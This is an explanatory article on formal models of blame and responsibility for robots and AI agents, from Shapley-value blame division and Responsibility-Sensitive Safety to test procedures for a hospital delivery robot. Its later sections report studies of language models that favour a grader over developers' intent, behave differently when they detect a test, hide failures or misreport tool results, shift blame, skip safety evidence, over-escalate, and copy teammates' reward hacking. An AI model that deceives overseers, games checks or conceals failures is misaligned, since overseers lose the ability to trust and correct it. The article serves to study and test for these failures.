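Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to calculate how blameworthy the group is and then divide the result among its members. The group's score has the same form as the single-agent definition, but the alternatives are now things the group could have achieved by coordinating. The fishermen might have installed sensors to record each catch, or persuaded politicians to set a limit. For each alternative, the modeller estimates how likely the fish would have been to die out and how much the coordination would have cost:

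group blameworthiness = the maximum, over all alternatives, of fall in probability × (N − extra cost to the group) / N

If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating is very hard and the group's blameworthiness score is close to 0. If they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, the score is high. The score depends on whether they could have coordinated, not on whether they wanted to.

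The two robots can agree by radio with almost no effort. An agreement to stay away would have lowered the chance of a blocked exit from 1 to 0, so their score as a group is 1. To divide this score between the robots, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount by which the group's score rises when that member joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join. If robot A joins first, the score rises from 0 to 0.05. If A joins second, it rises from 0.05 to 1. A's share is the average of 0.05 and 0.95, which is 0.5, and B's share is the same.

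Friedenberg and Halpern want the division of blame to meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's score, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and if an agent contributes at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. H. P. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

Using the share instead of the robot's own score can change what the robot does. Suppose parking at the exit is worth 3 points of task value and the weight on blame is 20, one of the weights tried earlier for the corridor. With its own score of 0.05, the robot subtracts only 1 point, so it parks. With a share of 0.5, it subtracts 10 points, so it stays away, and its share is then 0. But if the other robot runs different software and parks anyway, the first robot has given up 3 points for nothing. The method works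 best if the hospital sets up both robots the same way.

The modeller also has to decide whose beliefs to use. The equal split treats the two robots symmetrically. But robot A knows it has parked, and from its point of view B could not have cleared the exit alone. Using A's beliefs lowers B's individual score to 0 and changes the shares to 0.525 for A and 0.475 for B.

Friedenberg and Halpern's longer example shows how beliefs and costs affect the shares. A committee of seven votes on a bill that needs four votes. Everybody agrees that the bill should pass, but some members would benefit from voting against it as long as it passes anyway. Five vote no, and it fails. One of the five had thought each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also thought that any group of members could apply social pressure, which would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points and cost 100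 for each member of the group. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000. The published results fit a value of 5,000 for N.

| What is different | Group's score | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
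| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A member who votes yes still gets a small share of the blame, because she could have put pressure on the others. If pressure is less effective, the group's score falls but the member's share rises slightly, because her own vote matters more.

Some philosophers would reject dividing the blame at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients. The law sometimes avoids dividing it too. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the people at fault, who must then try to get some of it back from the others. But Friedenberg and Halpern also cite Ferey and Dehez, who found that Shapley shares fit some earlier court decisions about damage that several people caused in sequence.

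Dividing the blame also has a practical drawback. If 20 identical robots could each block the exit, and could all have agreed to stay away, the group's score is 1 and each robot's share is 0.05. That is as low as the score that originally let the two robots park. The calculation also grows quickly, because each extra robot doubles the number of possible groups.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) also uses the Shapley value, but doesn't need to estimate the cost of coordination. It assumes that everyone outside a group would have done their best to prevent the harm. In the fire-exit case, this again gives each robot 0.5, without using the 0.95.

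In the paper's example, two driverless cars approach a junction in the snow. If they brake, the first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. The chance of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.12 if both had. The first car's share of the blame is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both cars had braked.

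The first car gets the larger share of the blame because its brakes work better, so braking would have done more good. This is reasonable after a crash, but it gives manufacturers a bad incentive. If the first car's brakes were as poor as the second's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32, while the lowest achievable risk of a crash would rise from 0.12 to 0.36. An investigator should therefore treat the choice of brakes as an earlier decision and assess it separately.

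### When nobody could have guaranteed a better outcome

Some researchers use a stricter test that involves no probabilities. Under a principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have done otherwise. Several recent papers take this to mean that the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

This test can leave nobody responsible, which is called a responsibility gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories that decide at the same time whether to dump a pollutant in a river. If either one dumps it, the fish die. Neither factory can guarantee that the fish live, so neither is individually responsible if they die. The fire exit example has the same gap. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes a president who authorises a missile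 strike that two officers must launch by turning their keys simultaneously. If they don't, nobody is responsible for the failure to launch, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch.

Taking turns closes part of the gap. Suppose robot A decides first and B can see what A does. If A stays away, B can guarantee a clear exit, so B is responsible if it parks. If A parks, still nobody is responsible, because A could not have stopped B from parking later. The hospital could close the rest of the gap by letting a robot reserve the space in front of the exit and keep it empty.

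The test can also count too many people as responsible. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a driver brakes at a yellow light and a lorry hits his car from behind. The lorry driver could have prevented the crash by braking. The car's driver could also have prevented it by driving on, so he counts as responsible too, although he was only trying to obey the law. The test does not account for norms, such as the rule that drivers should leave enough room to stop.

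### Anticipating responsibility

All of these methods assess what agents have already done. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, want an agent to use the same reasoning when it chooses a plan. In responsibility anticipation, the agent works out before acting which outcomes a plan could make it responsible for. Parker and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility, all of which require that the outcome was avoidable:

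- *Active responsibility*: the agent's own actions guarantee the outcome, whatever the others do.
- *Passive responsibility*: the agent could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else did the same.
- *Contributive responsibility*: the agent belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome, and the actions of the other members would not have guaranteed it alone.

The third kind covers cases that the other two miss. Suppose three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No single man guaranteed the fall or could have prevented it by stopping. But any two of them together guaranteed it, so all three have contributive responsibility.

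An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one possible situation, for at least one thing the other agents might do. If robot A parks at the fire exit, B might stay away, and then A could have kept the exit clear by staying away too. Parking therefore carries anticipated passive responsibility, but staying away does not, because A cannot keep the exit clear if B parks there. A robot that avoids anticipated passive responsibility will stay away even if it is 95% sure that the other will park. If both robots follow this policy, they keep the exit clear without communicating.

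Parker and colleagues prove that this works more generally. If every agent follows a plan that could never make it passively responsible for missing a goal, the group will reach the goal, as long as the goal is possible. They prove this by contradiction. If the group missed a goal it could have reached, at least one agent would have contributive responsibility. But any such agent could also have anticipated being passively responsible, which contradicts the assumption that every agent's plan ruled this out.

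However, an agent may have no plan that is free of anticipated responsibility. Suppose the two robots meet head-on in a corridor and each has to choose a side. Whichever side robot A chooses, B might choose the side that makes them collide, and A could then have avoided the collision by choosing differently. A therefore has anticipated responsibility either way. The robots need a convention, such as keeping left, or a way to communicate.

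The method can also make agents too cautious. In Parker and colleagues' main example, a driverless car arrives at a junction and doesn't know whether a second car has already crossed. If it moves off, it might cause a collision that it could have avoided by waiting, whereas it cannot be responsible for a collision if it waits. But if both cars wait forever, each will be actively responsible for its own failure to cross.

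An engineer could check for anticipated responsibility with existing planning software. Parker and colleagues show how to express the problem in PDDL, a standard language for describing planning tasks. To find out whether a plan carries anticipated passive responsibility, the planner works with two copies of the world:

1. In the first copy, the agent follows its intended plan and the bad outcome occurs.
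2. In the second copy, the agent does something else and the bad outcome does not occur.
3. The other agents do exactly the same things in both copies.

If the planner can find actions that meet all three conditions, the agent could end up passively responsible. The planner repeats the search for each possible starting situation. The search problem is NP-complete, so solving it can be slow in the worst case, but comparable planning problems for a single agent are in the same complexity class. Parker and colleagues outline the method but leave a full implementation to future work.

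### Several goals and the role of excuses

The car at the junction has two goals, to avoid a collision and to get across. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) extend their theory to agents with several goals, which can differ in priority. Their example is Anna, a robot that waters plants, empties bins and does other jobs in a shopping centre. A customer, Ben, can help or get in the way, and Anna doesn't know what he will do.

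Suppose one plan lets Anna finish two jobs if Ben goes left and none if he goes right, and another plan does the reverse. Whichever she picks, she may end up passively responsible for two unfinished jobs. That seems unfair, so Parker and colleagues let her excuse not using the other plan by showing that her own would have done better if Ben had acted differently. The excuse fails if the other plan would have been at least as good whatever Ben did. Passive responsibility that she can't excuse in this way is *inexcusable*.

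They considered a stricter test, under which Anna's plan must have had a chance of beating the alternative by at least as much as it lost. This test can produce circular rankings. In one of their examples, it ranks the first plan above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

With the simpler test, minimising responsibility is equivalent to following two well-known rules from decision theory. A plan minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when it is *non-dominated*, which means no other plan does at least as well in every case and better in some. A plan minimises ordinary passive responsibility exactly when it minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent achieved and the best it could have achieved, given what the others did. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one plan always meets both conditions, and recommend choosing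 such a plan.

These rules guide the hospital robot less well than the earlier calculation does. Each of its three options does best in some circumstances, so none is dominated and the robot has an excuse for choosing any of them. The corridor is best if nobody steps out and the detour would have been slow, the detour is best if somebody steps out in the corridor, and waiting is best if there would have been a collision on either route. If the hospital puts visitors' safety before prompt delivery, the robot minimises worst-case regret by waiting, because only waiting rules out an avoidable fall. Yet the detour has only a 0.01 chance of a collision, while waiting has a 0.40 chance of making the medicine late.

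Both rules ignore these probabilities. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that minimising worst-case regret is not always best, since another plan might do much better overall. Their method suits situations where nobody can say how likely the other agents are to take each action. A hospital with good incident records should use the probabilities.

*Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution* (Karimian, 2025) extends the theory to coalitions whose members act at the same time. The thesis also distinguishes whether an agent could have prevented the outcome from whether its actions were part of what actually caused it. These are easy to confuse in an accident report, but they have different answers in an example about an attempted murder, so Karimian defines a combined notion of responsibility that requires both conditions.

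### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Driverless cars are the best-developed case of a machine that plans around fault. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), all at the driverless technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot guarantee that no other car will hit it, so the rules are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident.

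RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care when an act could harm others. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car must keep far enough back to stop if the car in front suddenly brakes. The minimum distance is:

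distance = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car might still accelerate at a rate of up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is 0.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3 m/s², b_r is 4 m/s² and b_f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it starts to brake and another 57.8 metres while braking. The front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 metres.

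If the gap becomes smaller than this, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f or drive backwards. If every car on the road follows the rules and the assumptions hold, there are no collisions.

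The assumptions don't always hold. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres and the rear car needs a gap of 48.2 metres. A rear car that kept a gap of 43.2 metres and did only the minimum the rule requires would hit the front car at about 23 km/h. Under RSS, the rear car is not to blame for this crash unless it could have avoided it by braking harder or swerving without causing another accident.

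A designer could reduce blameless crashes by assuming that other cars can brake harder. But if the rear car assumes that the front car could stop instantly, it must stay 68.2 metres behind, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally. They think regulators should choose the values, since these determine what every driver may assume about the others. When they wrote, no standard covered the safety of a driverless car's decisions, as opposed to faults in its hardware and software.

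They preferred rules to a safety record because a convincing record would take too long to build. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a driverless car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

Other researchers have checked parts of the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the rules for driving in line don't collide. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) added delays to the model, which can make two cars disagree about when the danger began. Its main theorem about RSS states only that a car following the policy will not be responsible for an accident.

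In RSS, blame tracks harm fairly closely because it is calculated from physical distances, and because there would be no collisions if everyone complied. But a blameless agent can still be in a collision when somebody breaks the rules or an assumption fails. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* that human drivers may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out, so RSS is a poor fit for roads they share with driverless cars. The same problem would arise in a hospital corridor. The hospital could limit the robot's speed near doorways so that it can stop for a visitor who steps out at a normal pace, but a child might run out, and a frail visitor might not be able to get out of the way.

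### Measuring how agents restrict each other

George and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require everyone to follow the same rules. It is based on how much one road user reduces another's safe options. They compare what an agent did with a default move that a norm prescribes for it, such as staying still:

restriction of B by A = (B's safe moves if A makes the default move − B's safe moves now) / B's safe moves if A makes the default move

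A result of 1 means A has left B with no safe move and is completely responsible for B's situation. A positive result means A is being *assertive* and has left B fewer safe moves than the default would. A negative result means A is being *courteous* and has left B more safe moves than the default would.

In a simple simulation, two agents, A and B, are in a single lane divided into squares. If A stays still, B has six moves that don't lead to a collision. If A moves one square towards B, B has five, so the restriction is 1/6, or about 0.17. If A moves one square away, B has seven, and the restriction is −0.17.

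The choice of norm can reverse the result. Suppose the lane is a busy road where the default is to move forward two squares. If A makes the default move, B has only four safe moves. If A instead moves forward one square, B has five, so the move that was assertive before is now courteous, with a restriction of −0.25. Somebody therefore has to choose the default moves, which George and colleagues admit is hard to do for every situation.

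The measure is useful when an agent is caught between two others. In another simulation, a car waits at a junction with one car approaching from behind and another crossing in front. When the car behind speeds up, its restriction of the middle car rises from 0.3 to 0.7. It stays at 0.7 whether the middle car is hit from behind, gets away safely, or moves too far forward and hits the crossing car. It falls to 0.4 if the crossing car stops, because the middle car then has more room. The measure also shows the influence of the car that wasn't in the collision, which an ordinary accident report might leave out.

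George and colleagues' version considers only one moment and treats every move as equally likely. It also requires much more computation as the number of agents grows, which makes it too slow for a moving car. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the method from movement between squares to continuous movement. It also shows how one agent in a crowd could compare different accelerations and directions and choose the combination that restricts the others least. To do this before acting, the agent would have to predict what the others will do.

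A hospital robot could use a measure like this to detect that it is forcing visitors against a wall, even if it never touches them. But the number of safe moves is only a rough guide to harm. Losing two safe moves may not matter to a healthy visitor who has six, but someone on crutches might have only two to begin with. The designer should count the moves that each person can make.

### Sharing decisions with a human

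The other agent is often a human who supervises the robot. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* considers systems in which an AI makes the easy decisions and passes the rest to a person. After a mistake, the method checks whether the AI requested help and whether the person would have made the same mistake working alone.

The paper tests this on chest X-rays. An image model diagnosed pneumonia when it was confident and asked for help when it was not. The "doctor" was actually a stronger image model. The system made 158 mistakes:

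| What happened | Mistakes | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asked for help and the doctor was wrong | 2 | The doctor |
| The AI did not ask, and the doctor would also have been wrong | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| The AI did not ask, and the doctor would have been right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |

The middle row is the most debatable, because asking for help would not have prevented any of those 83 mistakes. The paper assigns responsibility anyway, on the grounds that a trustworthy AI should always consider whether a person might do better. This is a sensible design norm, but it means the figures don't measure how many mistakes a better rule for asking would have prevented, which is at most 73.

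The test also leaves out much of what makes supervision difficult. An image model doesn't get tired or skip a case because it is busy. A real doctor might also see the AI's answer and trust it too much. The paper doesn't discuss cases where the AI asks for help but misleads a doctor who would have been right on her own, making an avoidable mistake possible even though the AI asked. Because the doctor is responsible whenever the AI asks, an AI could reduce its responsibility by asking about everything.

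The paper rejects the Shapley value for this kind of work, partly because an agent that does more of the task may get more of the blame. Dividing blame between a human and a machine is also a problem if, for example, a nurse must approve the hospital robot's route and either of them could replace it with any other route at the same cost. Either could have prevented a bad outcome alone, so the Shapley value splits the blame equally between them.

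That halves all the robot's blame estimates. The corridor's weighted estimate falls from 0.27 to 0.135, and the detour's from 0.11 to 0.055. With a weight of 20 on blame, the corridor's total is 10 − 2.7 = 7.3 and the detour's is 8 − 1.1 = 6.9. Without the nurse, the totals were 4.6 and 5.8, and the robot took the detour. Now it proposes the corridor, although the visitors are in as much danger as before. If the nurse relies on the robot to have considered the risk, the extra safeguard has made a collision more likely.

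The robot should therefore use the undivided estimate when it chooses a route, as if nobody else could prevent the harm. The hospital can divide the blame after an accident, when it needs to decide who should answer for what. To do that, it needs a record of what the robot proposed, what the robot told the nurse about the risk, and whether she had enough time and information to say no.

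## Testing whether avoiding blame also avoids harm

With the hospital's original figures, the detour has both the lowest blame estimate and the lowest expected harm. A robot that avoids blame and a robot that avoids harm would both take it, so the hospital can't tell from this choice which kind it has. To find out, it needs cases where the two would choose differently.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in language models. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' intentions. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented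 documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, but 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In tests of coding style, later versions also tended to favor the grader over users or developers more often.

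This is only indirect evidence about robots. The versions came from a training run without safety training, and the grader scored code, not blame. But a blame model also gives scores, and a robot that learns by trial and error to improve its score could learn ways to do so that don't protect visitors.

A tester can give two copies of the robot the same facts about how badly each outcome hurts people, but different blame models. In one model, nurses blame the robot far more for collisions than for late medicine, and the other model reverses this. If the copies take different routes, the nurses' modeled opinions are affecting the robot's choice even though the harm is the same.

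### A test procedure

The full test could go like this:

1. List cases in which blame and harm should favour different options. Build them in pairs that differ in one respect, such as a witness or an order from a nurse.
2. Before running anything, write down the blame estimate and the expected harm of every option.
3. Run the robot in simulation with the software it will use on the ward.
4. Compare its choice with the least harmful option. Its *excess harm* is the expected harm of what it chose minus the lowest expected harm available.
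5. Count the falls and late doses in the simulation, and ask nurses and visitors to rate recordings of the runs, to check both predictions.

If a collision again counts as three late doses, the expected harm is 3 × 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.32 for the corridor, 0.13 for the detour and 0.40 for waiting. The risks should come from incident reports or the simulation, because a robot that supplied its own estimates could pass the test by underestimating the danger. Rare harm takes many runs to measure, since even 300 trips without a collision would show only that the risk per trip is probably below 1%.

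The test cases should also include two robots blocking a fire exit, each with almost no individual blame, and collisions in which the robot followed every rule. If a language model controls the robot, the cases should look like ordinary work, because Højmark and colleagues found that some models detected a test and chose what they predicted the testers wanted to see.

### When the safer options become expensive

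Suppose the hospital values the robot's time more highly, which raises the cost of both the detour and waiting to 9. N remains 10, and the risks remain the same.

| Option | Cost | Blameworthiness for a collision | Blameworthiness for late medicine | Weighted blame | Weighted expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Detour | 9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
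| Waiting | 9 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Both alternatives now cost 8 more than the corridor, so the discount multiplies the corridor's blame by 0.2. The robot takes the corridor, with an excess harm of 0.19. Over 1,000 urgent deliveries, it would cause about 90 more collisions than on the detour and prevent about 80 late doses. A veto would not stop it, because the corridor's discounted blame of 0.02 is below the threshold of 0.05, and neither would a penalty, because the corridor has both the highest task value and the lowest blame.

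Only the discount can make this blame estimate rank the options differently from expected harm. Without it, an option's blameworthiness for a collision is its collision risk minus the lowest collision risk available, and the same is true for lateness. The lowest risks here are 0 for a collision and 0.02 for lateness. Every option's weighted blame would therefore be its expected harm minus 0.02, which gives 0.30, 0.11 and 0.38 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

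To find this failure, the tester raises the costs of the detour and of waiting, keeps the risks fixed, and checks whether the robot changes route. If the two costs are equal, the robot switches to the corridor once they pass about 7.3. Raising only one of them to 9 does not make it switch, because the other option still avoids a collision at low cost, so a tester who changed one cost at a time would miss the failure.

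A larger N weakens the discount, and any N above about 12.6 makes the robot choose the detour again, but the failure would return if costs rose again. A better solution is to decide which costs can excuse anything. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner included the discount for people like the man who could save a stranger only by dying himself. Saving battery charge is a poor excuse for a visitor's broken hip. If an alternative would hurt somebody, such as a porter who might strain her back, the designer can add that injury to the model as another outcome and drop the discount.

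### Staying ignorant

If the blame model uses the robot's actual beliefs, the robot can also lower its blame estimate by not checking its camera. To test for this, the tester can offer the robot an optional check and vary what the robot must do if the result is bad. If the robot checks less often when a bad result would require the detour, it may be avoiding the information.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested four language models in a similar way. Each model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points and a failed one lost 150. In one set of scenarios, all four models always inspected when doing so lost no points and created no duties. Deducting 60 points for inspecting reduced the inspection rate to between 18% and 72%, depending on the model. A duty to fix any problem had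 much less effect. When inspecting lost no points and the duty did not threaten to cancel the launch, the lowest rate was 86%. None of the models' explanations for skipping the evidence expressed a wish to stay ignorant, although an explanation can leave out the real reason.

These models seem to have skipped inspecting the evidence to save points rather than to avoid blame, but they still made poor decisions about when to inspect. If every missed problem caused a failed launch, inspecting would be worth up to 15 points at a 10% risk of a problem and up to 105 points at a 70% risk. Yet across the main test, raising the risk from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The test also offered inspection as an explicit choice, whereas a robot on a ward would have to realise that it should inspect.

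To address this failure, the designer can base blame on the beliefs the robot should have had, as with the doctor who never read the warning. But a robot cannot calculate what an unused camera would have shown, so the designer has to turn this principle into a rule. For example, the robot could assume a collision risk of 0.10 until a recent image shows that the corridor is clear. Failing to check would then raise the estimated blame for using the corridor, which would give the robot a reason to check.

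### Waiting and asking too often

Komatsu and colleagues found that people blamed a robot more for killing one person than for letting four die. A blame model trained on such judgements could favour doing nothing. To test for this, the designer can give the robot the same choice twice, reversing what happens by default. In one version, the robot is parked and will wait unless it sets off on the detour. In the other, it has just set off and will continue unless it stops. The risks are the same in both. A robot biased towards inaction will stay parked in the first version and keep going in the second.

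In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models on dilemmas that each had two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer. A friend will put it down only if the driver says to in the first version, and will do so unless the driver objects in the second. A model that chooses not to intervene both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models made this pair of choices in 6% to 55% of 218 dilemmas. In each of three model families, the larger model did so less often than the smaller one.

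The researchers had selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, which made the problem look more common. The average was about 30% on these dilemmas but 17% on a random sample from the larger set. A person might also stay out of it both times on principle, for example to leave the decision to the friend. The hospital robot has no such reason to let its starting position determine whether the medicine arrives on time.

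The tester should count intervening in both versions as an error, as well as choosing inaction in both, because the two are equally inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of inaction of the eight models, but it intervened in both versions 23% of the time. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering made them less likely to choose inaction in both versions, but somewhat more likely to intervene in both. Asking for a tentative answer and then the case against it made inaction more common. A robot that uses a language model should therefore work out the consequences of each option before it proposes one.

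*CORDA* (2026) found that language models followed an instruction to minimise harm more readily when they only had to pull a lever than when they had to harm somebody directly. Many people would share that reluctance, but a designer should not assume that a model will follow the instruction. It is more reliable to treat waiting as an action with its own risks, as the hospital calculation does.

A robot can also avoid blame by asking permission for everything. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) calls this over-escalation, which means asking for confirmation when it was clearly appropriate to act. To detect it, the tester needs some easy cases. Suppose the corridor is nearly empty, so the risk of a collision is 0.001 and the risk of late medicine is 0.02. Asking a busy nurse first raises the risk of lateness to 0.20. The expected harm is 0.023 for going and about 0.20 for asking, so the robot should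 go. If the model assigns no blame for asking, the robot will ask every time. The designer should score asking like any other option and count the delay it causes.

### Hiding or reframing what happened

People can only blame the robot for what they find out about. Suppose visitors who fall in the corridor often leave without telling anyone, so staff hear about only 30% of the falls. The robot's expected blame for taking the corridor then drops from 0.27 to 0.081, below the detour's 0.11, so it takes the corridor even though the danger there hasn't changed. It would do this whenever staff heard about fewer than about 41% of the falls. To test for this problem, the designer adds or removes witnesses and checks whether the route changes.

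The robot could also affect what people find out by omitting things from its reports. Evidence from software agents suggests that designers should take this seriously. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* found that all 11 language-model agents it tested sometimes hid failures from their users, even under ordinary instructions. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 building a playlist from a list of recommended songs. The agent followed an instruction in a supposed compliance notice to exclude some of the songs, then reported that the task was complete without mentioning the missing ones.

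*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. One version described routine work, and the other added pressure, a reward, a chance to go unnoticed or a conflict between goals. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what happened in 2% of the routine versions and 37% of the others. With the added conditions, the nine models' average rate was 51% for these tasks, 87% for long tasks and 37% for coding. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower for coding because tests can expose a false claim. A hospital robot's account of a fall is harder to check than a claim about code.

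Obvious temptation can make a model behave better. Claude Opus 5 deceived 19% of the time when the researchers combined all four conditions, compared with 59% with a reward alone, largely because it refused more tasks. A tester should therefore include mild, everyday pressure, such as a nurse who says she hopes there were no problems this time.

The main remedy is to calculate blame as if the observer will see everything. The blame estimate for the corridor then stays at 0.27 no matter how few witnesses there are. The robot can still use the nurse's actual point of view when it decides what to explain to her, but not when it chooses a route.

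The designer can also score concealment as a separate act by adding the outcome "the ward never learns of the fall" to the model. This outcome has a probability of 0.7 if the robot stays silent and 0 if it reports the fall. Reporting has almost no downside, so silence has a blameworthiness of 0.7. The hospital should also keep the logs where the robot cannot edit them.

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, "A visitor stepped backwards into my path" leaves out the crowd visible on the robot's camera. The tester can show the robot's report to one group of nurses and the full recording to another. If the first group blames the robot much less than the second, the report needs to include more.

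### Shifting blame to people

The robot could shift blame by getting a nurse to order it into the corridor or approve the route. The tester can run the same delivery with and without her order. If the order does not make the corridor safer, the robot should choose the same route both times. Using the undivided blame estimate removes the robot's incentive to shift blame this way, as long as an order does not lower that estimate.

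The robot might also blame other people in its account of an accident. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, gave language models 200 records of failures with no clear culprit. The models judged each record twice, once as the agent that had done the work and once as an outside reviewer. In 31 of 100 records involving two agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 blamed outside causes when it played the agent but blamed the agent when it played the reviewer.

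GPT-5.1 did this 23 times in the same records, but only 5 times in the 100 records involving a human user. It blamed the agent from both points of view in 94 of those 100 records. This suggests that the hospital's robot might accept blame for the nurse's mistakes, so the hospital shouldn't assume it will try to blame her. If the robot accepts blame for a wrong address, the address still needs to be corrected.

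Li and colleagues trained a small model to state its own view, argue the opposite, and then settle on a cause that fits the evidence. On financial questions where the researchers knew what had gone wrong, it found the right cause 71% of the time. The best larger model in the comparison, which did not have this training, did so 55% of the time.

A reviewer who relies on a robot's report may repeat the robot's mistake. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain with six agents, planted a fault at one step and asked a separate model, the auditor, to find it. Each agent had filed a report that could name a suspected step, and the report could mislead the auditor even if the agent was not dishonest. In 59.5% of the chains run by GPT-4.1 Mini, no agent named the right step. In those chains, the auditor found the fault 60% of the time when it read the original documents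 but only 4% of the time when it read the reports, compared with 20% for picking one of the five possible steps at random.

Deleting only the line that named a suspected step raised the auditor's accuracy from 4% to 45% when the agent had named the wrong step, but lowered it from 71% to 56% when the agent had named the right one. At these rates, deleting the line improves overall accuracy if agents name the wrong step more than about a quarter of the time. A hospital that doesn't know how reliably its robot identifies the right step should show reviewers the raw logs before the robot's assessment.

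### Adopting a misguided group's standards

As Briggs concedes, a robot that relies on the opinions of the people around it also takes on their moral blind spots. In the hospital, these could develop gradually. The detour has the lowest blame only if people blame the robot more for a collision than for a late dose. If hurried nurses start to object less to a visitor's fall than to a delay, and the robot keeps learning from their reactions, it will move into the corridor instead of taking the detour. To test for this, the designer can retrain the blame model on ratings from an imaginary ward where nobody minds collisions, then see whether the robot still takes the detour.

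Software agents can pick up bad standards from each other quickly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

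Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When a team had one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, but this fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated after one warning. Claude Opus 5.5 was not susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

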